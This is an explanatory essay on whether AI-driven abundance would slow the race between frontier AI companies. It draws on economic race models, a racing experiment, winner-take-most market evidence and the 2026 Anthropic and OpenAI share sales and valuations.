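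A larger prize doesn't slow the race. If the AI in the example were worth 900 instead of 90, racing would bring each company an expected gain of 100. The companies would run the same risk as before, but they would no longer wish that nobody were racing.

The paper considers several policies, including reducing the number of companies and controlling their resources, such as computing power, and concludes that each can help in some circumstances. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market above the critical size, it also raises the risk of doom, but below that size the risk falls because companies use enough of the extra resources for safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a market with few companies more dangerous.

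A company that could convincingly promise to go slower would also help, because its rivals would then slow down as well. A cautious public project that entered the race could help too. Bueno de Mesquita adds, in the school's account, that companies may support regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds everyone frees each from the pressure to cut corners.

### How much of the stake depends on winning

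The NBER paper gives the direction of these effects. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on a similar race. Three companies compete for a commercial prize that only one can win, and each also has a secure stake that it keeps unless there's a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the prize and all three stakes. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to put into research that makes AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field.

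Gan takes several numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan sets the advantage of arriving early so that the companies choose full speed, which means using half their computing power. That speed is therefore an assumption of the model, which can be used to find how the speed changes when the prize does.

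| Winner's payoff compared with a loser's | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 49% |
| 4 times | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 95% | 81% |

The companies would be much better off with a common limit on research. The limit that maximises their joint profits would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6 percent.

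As in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, only the ratio of the prize to the secure stakes matters. If AI made both a thousand times larger, every company would behave as before. The race would speed up if growth went mostly to the winner and slow down if it went mostly to the secure stakes.

Gan describes the pressure as a hurdle. It is the fall in cumulative risk that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay, and it equals

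Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly interest rate at which they discount the future, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds. Under a common rule the hurdle is r, or 0.25 percent. For three racing companies it is about 8.3 percent, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from each company ignoring the risk it imposes on the other two. Removing the prize gap would leave that last part in place, so the companies would still go too fast, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.

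The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. When Gan cuts the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule is smaller, and the contest explains about 44 percent of it, compared with 65 percent in the main case. (These are averages, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the ignored risk is removed first.)

Promises look less useful in Gan's analysis than in the NBER paper. If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would slow only from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In the main case, a company that slowed only a little would have no effect on its rivals, but if the prize were smaller relative to the secure stakes, its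 rivals would speed up.

All of this assumes that companies benefit from being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that companies may also delay to learn from a rival's experiments and mistakes. The prize gap in the contest formula is then negative, and no company wants to win. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci still expect companies to release AI too early when the first mover has a large enough advantage, and more so when the companies' technologies are similar.

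### Profits worth protecting

There is also a long-standing argument, from the study of price-fixing, that growth makes rivals compete less fiercely. Suppose two companies both charge a high price and make 50 a year each. Either could undercut the other and take the whole 100, but only for a year, because a price war would then leave both with nothing. If a dollar of next year's profit is worth d dollars today, keeping the price high is worth 50 / (1 − d), which is at least as much as undercutting when d is at least 0.5.

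Growth raises the value of peace. If profits grow every year, the condition becomes

d × (1 + growth rate) ≥ 0.5.

Suppose d is normally 0.9, but there's an even chance each year that a new technology makes the product worthless, which reduces d to 0.45. If profits are steady, the companies can't trust each other, but if profits grow by more than about 11 percent a year, they can. Regulators dislike such restraint when it keeps prices high, but the same incentive could keep companies to a slower and safer pace of development.

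The timing of profits matters here, not their size. Multiplying every year's profit by 1,000 doesn't change whether companies gain by undercutting each other, but a temporary boom makes undercutting more attractive. If d is 0.9 and this year's profits are ten times as large as any later year's, undercutting brings in 1,000, while cooperating is worth 500 now and 450 later, or 950 in total. Rivals are also more likely to fight when they expect profits to fall, because they have less future profit to protect.

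The argument fails if the winner of one round can't be punished in the next. A company that cuts prices has to face the same rival in the same market a year later. But if recursive self-improvement gave one company a lasting lead, its rival would have no way to retaliate, so the threat of retaliation would no longer discourage racing.

Fudenberg and Koh apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, two companies can each advance at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. In the simplest case, this risk is a constant λ (lambda). Each company's profit rises with its own capability at rate α (alpha) and falls with its rival's at rate β (beta).

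Their main result gives two cut-offs for λ. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't keep to a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing without limit is no longer stable, because a company would gain by holding back even against a rival that always raced. Between the cut-offs, the companies may race or keep to the safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, since its rival might keep racing.

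Abundance has two opposite effects on the companies. It gives them profits worth protecting, especially if they are patient, because patient companies care more about the profits a disaster would destroy. But if the growth comes from more capable AI, going faster also becomes more profitable. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the maximum speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so the companies can keep a safe pace at a risk of 0.9. If capability raised and lowered profits twice as strongly, the cut-offs would be 1 and 2, and the same risk would no longer be enough to hold them back. Faster safety research would help by letting profits grow without the risk.

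Companies can hold each other to a safe pace only if they can see when someone breaks it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. With the first set of numbers (and future profits discounted at a rate of 3 per period), companies can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 of a period. In that time, a racing company's own progress would more than triple its profits.

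Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the opposite about information because they modeled a single race, in which knowing that a rival is close is only a reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies compete repeatedly, so each can respond to what it sees. Which model fits better depends on whether one release decides everything, and a company might be able to change that by letting rivals see what it is building.

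### How people play the race

Few studies have tested these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants recruited online each played a company developing a technology against one rival. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

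Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A player who made unsafe choices every time and then won or tied had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Players who made fewer unsafe choices ran a proportionally smaller risk. The experiment therefore left out the shared disaster that most of the theory depends on.

The results did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 percent. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

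Racing was often a poor strategy when the risk of a setback was 90 percent. Against a rival that always chose unsafe development, a player who did the same would tie and keep about 7 units on average after allowing for the risk. A player who chose safe development once and unsafe development from then on would finish half a step behind but keep about 17 units, because only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Many participants seem to have raced anyway.

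Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, the state of the race did predict what participants chose. After a rival had made an unsafe choice, the odds that a participant would make one in the next round were about 1.9 times as high. When both had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Being ahead did not lower the odds for participants who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe.

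The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns are weaker evidence than a registered result would be. But they are what one would expect from Fudenberg and Koh's model when a race can go either way and each side responds to the other.

The prize was 100 in every group, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have raced harder for 1,000. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments that come closer to testing the gap between the winner's and losers' rewards. People in those experiments took greater risks when the winner got a larger share of the reward, and also when their own chance of winning was low.

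## Is frontier AI a winner-take-most market?

Companies race harder when the winner gets much more than the loser, so abundance is more likely to ease rivalry between AI companies if the runner-up can also expect to do well. In a winner-take-most market it can't, because one or two firms keep most of the profit for years. Google's long dominance of web search is an example. Rivals can copy a good product or make a better one, so to keep most of the profit the leader also needs an advantage that makes its lead hard to close, or customers who stay even after a rival has caught up.

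### How an early lead could last

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, which favours the company with the most customers. Suppose a competitive model costs $10 billion to train, and half of what customers pay goes on the computing power to serve them. A company with sales of $40 billion makes $10 billion after training costs, while one with sales of $20 billion breaks even.

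A bigger market does not necessarily have room for more companies, because companies can spend the extra revenue on training. If sales double and the cost of a competitive model doubles too, a smaller company that was breaking even still only breaks even. Costs do seem to be rising with revenue. Investment analyst Trevor Noren says in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s monster IPO is coming. Here’s what to know* (2026) that Anthropic's models "are only getting bigger and more expensive to train and operate". But paying to train one generation of models doesn't help a company much with the next, so high training costs limit how many companies can stay at the frontier without determining which ones.

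Data from users might favour the leader more directly. A company can learn from which answers people accept and where a coding task goes wrong, and use this to train its next model. More users then lead to a better model, which attracts more users. In web search, a US judge ordered Google to share its search data with smaller competitors (Weber and Renbarger, 2025, *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*). The evidence that user data gives the leader this kind of advantage in AI is weaker. OpenAI has long had the most popular chatbot, and so the most conversations to learn from, yet Anthropic overtook it among business customers in April 2026. Ordinary conversations may teach a model little about the programming work that businesses pay for, in which case Anthropic could be the one to benefit from its users' data.

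A company with existing products can add AI to them. Microsoft can put an assistant into its office software without persuading anyone to open a new account. Anthropic has no comparable product, and it depends on cloud providers that sell Claude alongside their own AI models. It has warned investors that these providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, NDTV Profit reported. AI companies can also gain distribution through acquisitions. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the consultancy Forrester, raises the possibility that Anthropic will acquire some of its partners, build Claude into their software and block other models. So far, though, Anthropic has grown from a minor competitor into one of the two largest while relying on rivals to distribute its product.

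Network effects are probably the weakest of these mechanisms in AI. A product has them if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as a telephone does. A chatbot's answers don't improve when a user's friend subscribes to it. Anthropic told investors that people who use Claude on their own recommend it at work, and that its use then spreads through their organisations, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free users in much the same way when they went public. This is a cheap way to find customers, but it doesn't stop them from leaving.

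### Why a growing market can be the fiercest

The money, time or trouble of changing suppliers might stop customers from leaving. Someone who changes chatbots may lose little more than their saved conversations, but a bank that has built Claude into its software would have to test a replacement, rewrite instructions that suited the old model and satisfy its compliance staff again.

PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) at six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs don't fade in the same way. It credits Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, with 54 percent of enterprise coding. Customers have built the tool into their systems for testing and releasing software, so replacing the model would not be enough to dislodge it. This account of large customers is plausible,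 but the note uses it to argue that revenue will last without measuring how many customers leave.

The economist Paul Klemperer showed in the 1980s that switching costs affect competition in two opposite ways. A supplier can charge existing customers more because leaving would cost them money. But companies know this, so they compete hard for customers who haven't chosen a supplier yet.

Suppose a company has 100 customers, each of whom would have to spend $40 to move to a rival, and its rivals sell at cost. The company charges everyone the same price. If it charges $40 above cost, it keeps its customers and earns $4,000 but attracts nobody new. If it matches its rivals, it earns nothing this year but can win newcomers. Next year it can charge each newcomer $40 above cost, which is worth $36 today at a discount of 10 percent a year. So the low price is better if it attracts more than about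 111 newcomers. A company should therefore keep its prices low while its market more than doubles each year and raise them once the market stops growing.

Rivals can make the same calculation and sell to each new customer at up to $36 below cost. A $36 loss uses up everything a company could later earn from that customer.

If companies expect AI to bring in many more customers, each has more reason to spend heavily now, before those customers settle on a supplier. The abundance argument leaves out this effect. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Four quarters of growth at that rate would more than quadruple it. If revenue growth is a fair guide to the number of new customers, AI companies should still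 be fighting for them.

### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI has not kept its large early lead. Weber and Renbarger reported that at the start of 2025 its annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion, compared with about $1 billion for Anthropic. A year earlier, they wrote, the top contest had seemed to be between Google and OpenAI, with Anthropic among the smaller companies. By September 2025 they counted five contenders.

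Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's reported $50 billion. Reports of OpenAI's revenue vary, so it isn't certain which company is ahead. If these figures are right, Anthropic has about 58 percent of their combined revenue and OpenAI has 42 percent. If profits were divided the same way, the gap between the two companies would be about 15 percent of their combined profits, which would be a small incentive to race.

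Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ross Hendricks, an analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thinks Anthropic has kept its lead since then. Mowshowitz is less sure, and wrote that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others. Users had disliked several of its models, including Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's new model, Astra, had impressed people.

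The third quarter was an imperfect test of customer loyalty. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 percent to 47 percent, but its revenue still rose by about $5.4 billion. Customers may have found it hard to leave, or demand may have been growing so fast that even a company with less popular models gained. Mowshowitz reports that some people blamed the slowdown on the season. A quarter in which the whole market barely grew would be a better test.

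None of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. These models are closed, meaning they are available only through their owners' services. Open models, which anyone can download and modify for free, trail closed ones such as Claude by only about four months on average, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's flagship.

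Some customers switch between models very easily. Vercel runs a platform that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Open models processed more than half of the platform's text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Since it handled less than half of the text, its average price per unit of text must have been at least about twice everyone else's.

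The difference between the two shares suggests that people use several models, with cheap ones for routine work and an expensive one for work where mistakes matter more. Developers on a platform like this can easily change models, so lock-in is unlikely to explain the higher price. It is more likely that Anthropic can charge more there because people think its models are better, which could change with the next release. However, Vercel's customers are probably more willing to switch than a bank that has signed a contract with one supplier.

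### What the prices and the prospectus show

The price of AI fell 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026, from $17 to 50 cents for the same amount of text at the same level of performance, according to figures from the investment research company Morningstar that TechCentral.ie reported. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September.

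The prices of the newest models vary much more than this suggests. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists July prices ranging from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. PitchBook argues that these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task, because an AI agent works in many steps and has to process more text each time it fails and tries again. An expensive model that succeeds at once can therefore cost less to use than one that needs several attempts. Customers who accept this have a reason to pay for the leading model, which makes a lead more valuable while it lasts.

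Morningstar's Malik Ahmed Khan said that even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset that cut. But Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

Falling prices are weak evidence that the market is competitive. By Klemperer's argument, companies would keep prices low in a growing market even if they could later charge captive customers much more. Prices after growth slows would be better evidence. Costs have also been falling, so a company can cut its prices a great deal without giving up profit.

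Anthropic's S-1 gives investors several reasons to doubt that the company's position will last. The company warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", TechCentral.ie reported. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) pointed out that this exposes the company directly to falling prices. These customers can also move part of their work elsewhere without cancelling anything. Two of them account for about a fifth of all revenue. The New Republic reported that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, both of which have their own AI models.

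Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there does not mean that Anthropic expects it to come true. Better evidence is that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. One bad model could do great damage to a company that has to earn most of its revenue again every six months.

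But this figure doesn't show that customers readily leave Anthropic. Customers who move from an old Claude model to a new one also add to the share of revenue from new models, and they may have done so because it was easier than switching to OpenAI. The 80 percent shows that customers want recent models. Measuring their loyalty would require knowing how many switched to a rival when its model was better, and the revenue figures don't show that.

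A winner-take-most market must offer the winner profits, and Anthropic has made little or no profit from its operations so far. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Kedrosky noted that it earned $1.1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of the year, more than its operating loss over the same period. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more in cash than it paid out in those six months. On either view, Anthropic does not yet have years of high profit as evidence that leading the market pays.

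### If AI does the research

Many people who build AI expect companies' leads over the past few years to be a poor guide to future leads once recursive self-improvement begins. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a demanding definition of the term, under which an AI system could design and develop its successor entirely by itself. The company wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

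Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan.

Self-improvement could make a short lead much more valuable. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and its rival is six months behind. If every generation takes 12 months, the rival is never more than one generation behind. But if each generation takes half as long as the last, because better AI does the research faster, the leader finishes its second generation in month 18, its third in month 21 and its fourth a month and a half later, when the rival has finished only its first.

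| Month | Generations behind if each takes 12 months | Generations behind if each takes half as long as the last | Generations behind if each takes half as long, but never less than three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 23.5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 1 | No limit | 2 |

The rival is always six months behind, but six months is a much bigger gap when generations come quickly. In the last column, where something such as a shortage of computing power stops generations from shortening indefinitely, the rival falls two generations behind and stays there.

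Some limit on how fast AI can improve itself seems likely, at least at first. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, AI would have to take over many jobs before it could improve itself unaided, including the theory behind new models, the engineering of large computer systems, the search for training data and the safety checks. Some of these are harder to automate than others, and if people still had to do one of them, the whole process could go no faster than they did. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, nevertheless estimates a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

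Even a runaway leader does not automatically keep its rival out. In the example, the rival reaches every stage six months after the leader. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those months to stop the rival from following, perhaps by outbidding it for computing power or taking so many of its customers that it can't pay for research. The rival can also shorten the delay by hiring the leader's researchers or buying access to its models. If SpaceX really is one of Anthropic's largest customers, the owner of Anthropic's competitor xAI is already paying for Claude.

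*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from before the release of GPT-5, argues that being behind in most technologies means having a slightly worse version. Edison and Ford became rich, but all developed countries now have electricity and cars, and other carmakers have become as important as Ford. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it began to improve itself without limit after crossing some threshold. The essay is sceptical of that scenario because computing power often limits progress.

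The essay also makes a version of the abundance argument. If AI compressed thousands of years of progress into a few, there would be so much to go round that whoever was in control would have little reason to deny others a comfortable life. But this depends on the winner's goodwill, and the essay admits that the condition is "doing a lot of work". A company that had lost its business to the winner could not claim a share if the winner refused, so its founders might well prefer to race.

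### A small chance of winning everything

Even a small chance of a permanent lead can drive a race. Suppose two companies expect an ordinary market worth 100, which the winner and loser will split 55 to 45. Winning is then worth 10 more than losing. Now suppose they think there is also a 10 percent chance that self-improving AI will let the winner take all of a market that has grown to 1,000. Winning is now worth 109 more than losing on average, and companies that care only about average results would put about 11 times as much effort into the contest. A 1 percent chance would roughly double their effort.

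Abundance makes this worse. If the market stayed at 100, a 10 percent chance of the winner taking everything would raise the average gap only to 19. The larger market increases the reward for winning without giving the loser anything, so even companies that expect leads to be short have a strong reason to prepare for a lasting one.

On this reasoning, caution also becomes riskier. Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, TechCentral.ie reported. A company that falls behind for this reason can recover with its next model if leads are short, but a delay of a few months could lose it the whole market if the first company to automate its research keeps the lead for good.

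A company may hurry to automate its research without believing that the market is winner-take-most. If its rivals' researchers work twice as fast with AI's help, it needs the same help just to keep up. Mowshowitz found a claim in Anthropic's prospectus that the company will lose without recursive self-improvement, but that is compatible with a market in which every company automates its research and none gets far ahead. Companies would automate at much the same pace in either kind of market. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

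### Evidence that could settle it

The test of whether self-improvement is making leads permanent is how much more the leader's AI can do than the AI its rivals have a few months later. The number of months by which rivals trail is a poor guide, because in the example it stays at six even as the leader pulls further ahead. The builders who expect a lasting lead would have a strong case if the tasks that only the leading model can do became much more numerous with each release, and the same company stayed ahead through several rounds of its rivals' releases. They would probably be wrong if the lead kept passing from one company to another while AI did most of the research at all of them.

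If switching costs are high, a company should be able to raise its prices and keep its customers once market growth slows, even when a rival has a better model. If a company has to match every price cut, or loses large customers within a quarter or two of a bad release, switching costs are low. Rising profits at one or two companies while the others' profits fell would also point towards a winner-take-most market.

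One warning sign of a winner-take-most market would be a leading company that stopped selling access to its best model and kept it for its own research. These companies currently earn money by letting others, including competitors in some cases, use their most capable systems. Giving up that income would make sense if the company thought it could gain more by improving its AI faster than anyone else. But it might also withhold the model because it was dangerous, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied.

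Companies might not recognise a decisive lead at first. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors in November it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. The company added that it had not always noticed right away when development sped up, and might not notice in time in the future.

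## Can a company give up returns its investors expect?

A technology can make a society much richer without making the companies behind it rich. If a new medicine costs a dollar to make and anyone may copy it, nearly all the benefit goes to patients rather than the inventor. An AI company could therefore help bring about the expansion that Drexler describes and still go bankrupt.

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of what their innovations are worth to society, and that nearly all the rest goes to customers through lower prices. He used figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that innovators capture about 7 percent of the value at first, and that competition then removes about a fifth of their extra profit each year. If an invention saves the world $100 a year, the inventor earns about $7 in the first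 year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while the savings continue.

Nordhaus's estimate is an average for a whole economy, and the rate of a fifth a year was his own judgement. Some companies do far better, as Google has with web search. The estimate also treats innovators as a group, so one company might capture their whole share and the others nothing.

If the world's output grew 1,000-fold, as on Drexler's scale, even 2.2 percent of it would be about 22 times what the world produces today. But AI companies have to pay their suppliers long before then, and their investors have already paid for much of the growth they hope to see.

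### What investors have already paid for

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its original range of $70 to $78, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. The previous record for a listing was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately.

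Investors were unsure what Anthropic was worth. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers valued it at up to $2 trillion in early October, then at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell. The final offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price, while the main US indexes fell more than 2 percent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Three trading days later, the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

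Reports of Anthropic's value from early December are hard to reconcile. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a Brazilian article relaying the Financial Times, put it at about $1.4 trillion, a little less than at the sale. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story from the same week, reported that the shares were 45 percent above the offer price.

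OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June and hoped to complete it in 2026, but now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had found only about $11 billion of that by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Even the lower valuation is almost 50% higher than the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March, a figure from Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* (2026).

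A rough calculation shows how much revenue these valuations require. Investors in risky shares might want a return of 10 percent a year, which has to come from a rising share price because neither company is likely to pay dividends soon. The table assumes that in five years each company will keep a quarter of its annual revenue as profit and be worth 25 times that profit, as large, established technology companies often are.

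| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation today | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Valuation needed in five years | $2.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| Annual profit needed | $97 billion | $81 billion |
| Annual revenue needed | $387 billion | $322 billion |
| Recent revenue, as an annual rate | $68 billion | $50 billion |

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 42 percent a year for five years, and OpenAI's by about 45 percent. Those rates would be hard to sustain, although Anthropic grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Higher profit margins would lower the required growth rate, and selling more shares to pay for computing power would raise it.

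In Drexler's example, A starts with half of a small total, so a secure share of a larger one is a gain. But someone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 could lose money even if the company grew. If its revenue doubled and then stopped growing, which most businesses would consider a success, the company would be worth about $850 billion on the table's assumptions, and the investor would have lost more than 40 percent. The more people believe in abundance, the more they pay for the shares, and the more the company has to earn before its investors feel they have gained anything.

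These targets look high by Nordhaus's estimate. Together the two companies would need about $177 billion in annual profit. If AI companies kept 2.2 percent of the value they created, AI would have to create about $8 trillion of value a year, roughly 7 percent of the world's current output, and that would leave nothing for Google, Meta or xAI. Investors may expect AI to be worth much more than that. They may also expect the leading companies to keep an unusually large share, which is likelier in a winner-take-most market, but in that case not every company can deliver the returns its investors expect.

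### Bills that do not shrink

Both companies have promised to buy enormous amounts of computing power. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion worth by the end of the decade, the Journal reported. Spread evenly over the four years from 2027, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue.

Figures for Anthropic's spending commitments depend on what they include. Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that the company must pay whatever happens to its business. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* put the deals it can't cancel at roughly $500 billion. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's revised prospectus gave a total of $895.4 billion at the end of September. That total probably includes contracts the company could still get out of.

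One of these contracts is with SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. From December 2026, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month for chips that SpaceX runs, according to the filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, the L.A. Times noted.

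Long computing commitments are dangerous for a company whose customers are on short contracts. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, a fixed computing bill of 60 and other costs of 30 that rise and fall with sales, leaving a profit of 10. If it loses a fifth of its customers, revenue falls to 80 and the other costs to 24, but the computing bill stays at 60, so the company loses 4. If it keeps those customers by cutting its prices by a fifth, it loses 10. If it rented computing power only as needed, it would still make a profit after losing a fifth of its customers.

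Fixed bills can also make the race more intense. In the simple contest, the winner gets 600 and the loser gets 400, and each company spends 50 on trying to win because the prize gap is only 200. If each company must also pay a bill of 450, and any company still operating gets future business worth 1,000, the winner has 1,150 after paying its bill. The loser is 50 short, and if nobody lends it the money, it fails and its shareholders get nothing. The prize gap is then 1,150, and each company spends about 288.

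Investors could keep the losing company from failing. Anyone who believed its future business was worth close to 1,000 would be willing to cover a shortfall of 50, perhaps in return for shares. The company could also rent its spare chips to other companies, including the one that took its customers. It fails only if investors have lost faith in its future, but falling behind is a common reason to lose faith.

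OpenAI's experience in late 2026 is a mild case. Its newest model, GPT-6.2, disappointed users, and at the end of November its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its own plan. Raising money became harder around the same time. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, and Exame reported that investors doubted the two companies should have such similar valuations. Investors' waning enthusiasm for AI shares in general also contributed, so the weak demand for OpenAI's shares does not show how much one poor model hurts a company.

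OpenAI is not close to failing. It had more than $130 billion at the end of September, and it expects to use up about $40 billion of cash in 2027. But that forecast depends on revenue of $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and none of its costs fell, the company would burn about $95 billion that year, and its money would last less than a year and a half. Anthropic has more room, with $131 billion before its share sale plus most of the $107 billion from the sale. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that he would like to borrow at some point, according to the Korea Times. Borrowing would add interest to the payments that Anthropic can't avoid.

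Investor pressure has already shortened OpenAI's planning. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December that investors would soon examine the company's figures more closely and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. This makes the company more like the actor who decides one doubling at a time and so has reason to take bigger risks.

### OpenAI's limit on profit

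OpenAI once capped how much its investors could earn. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit to spend for humanity's benefit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff if it succeeded.

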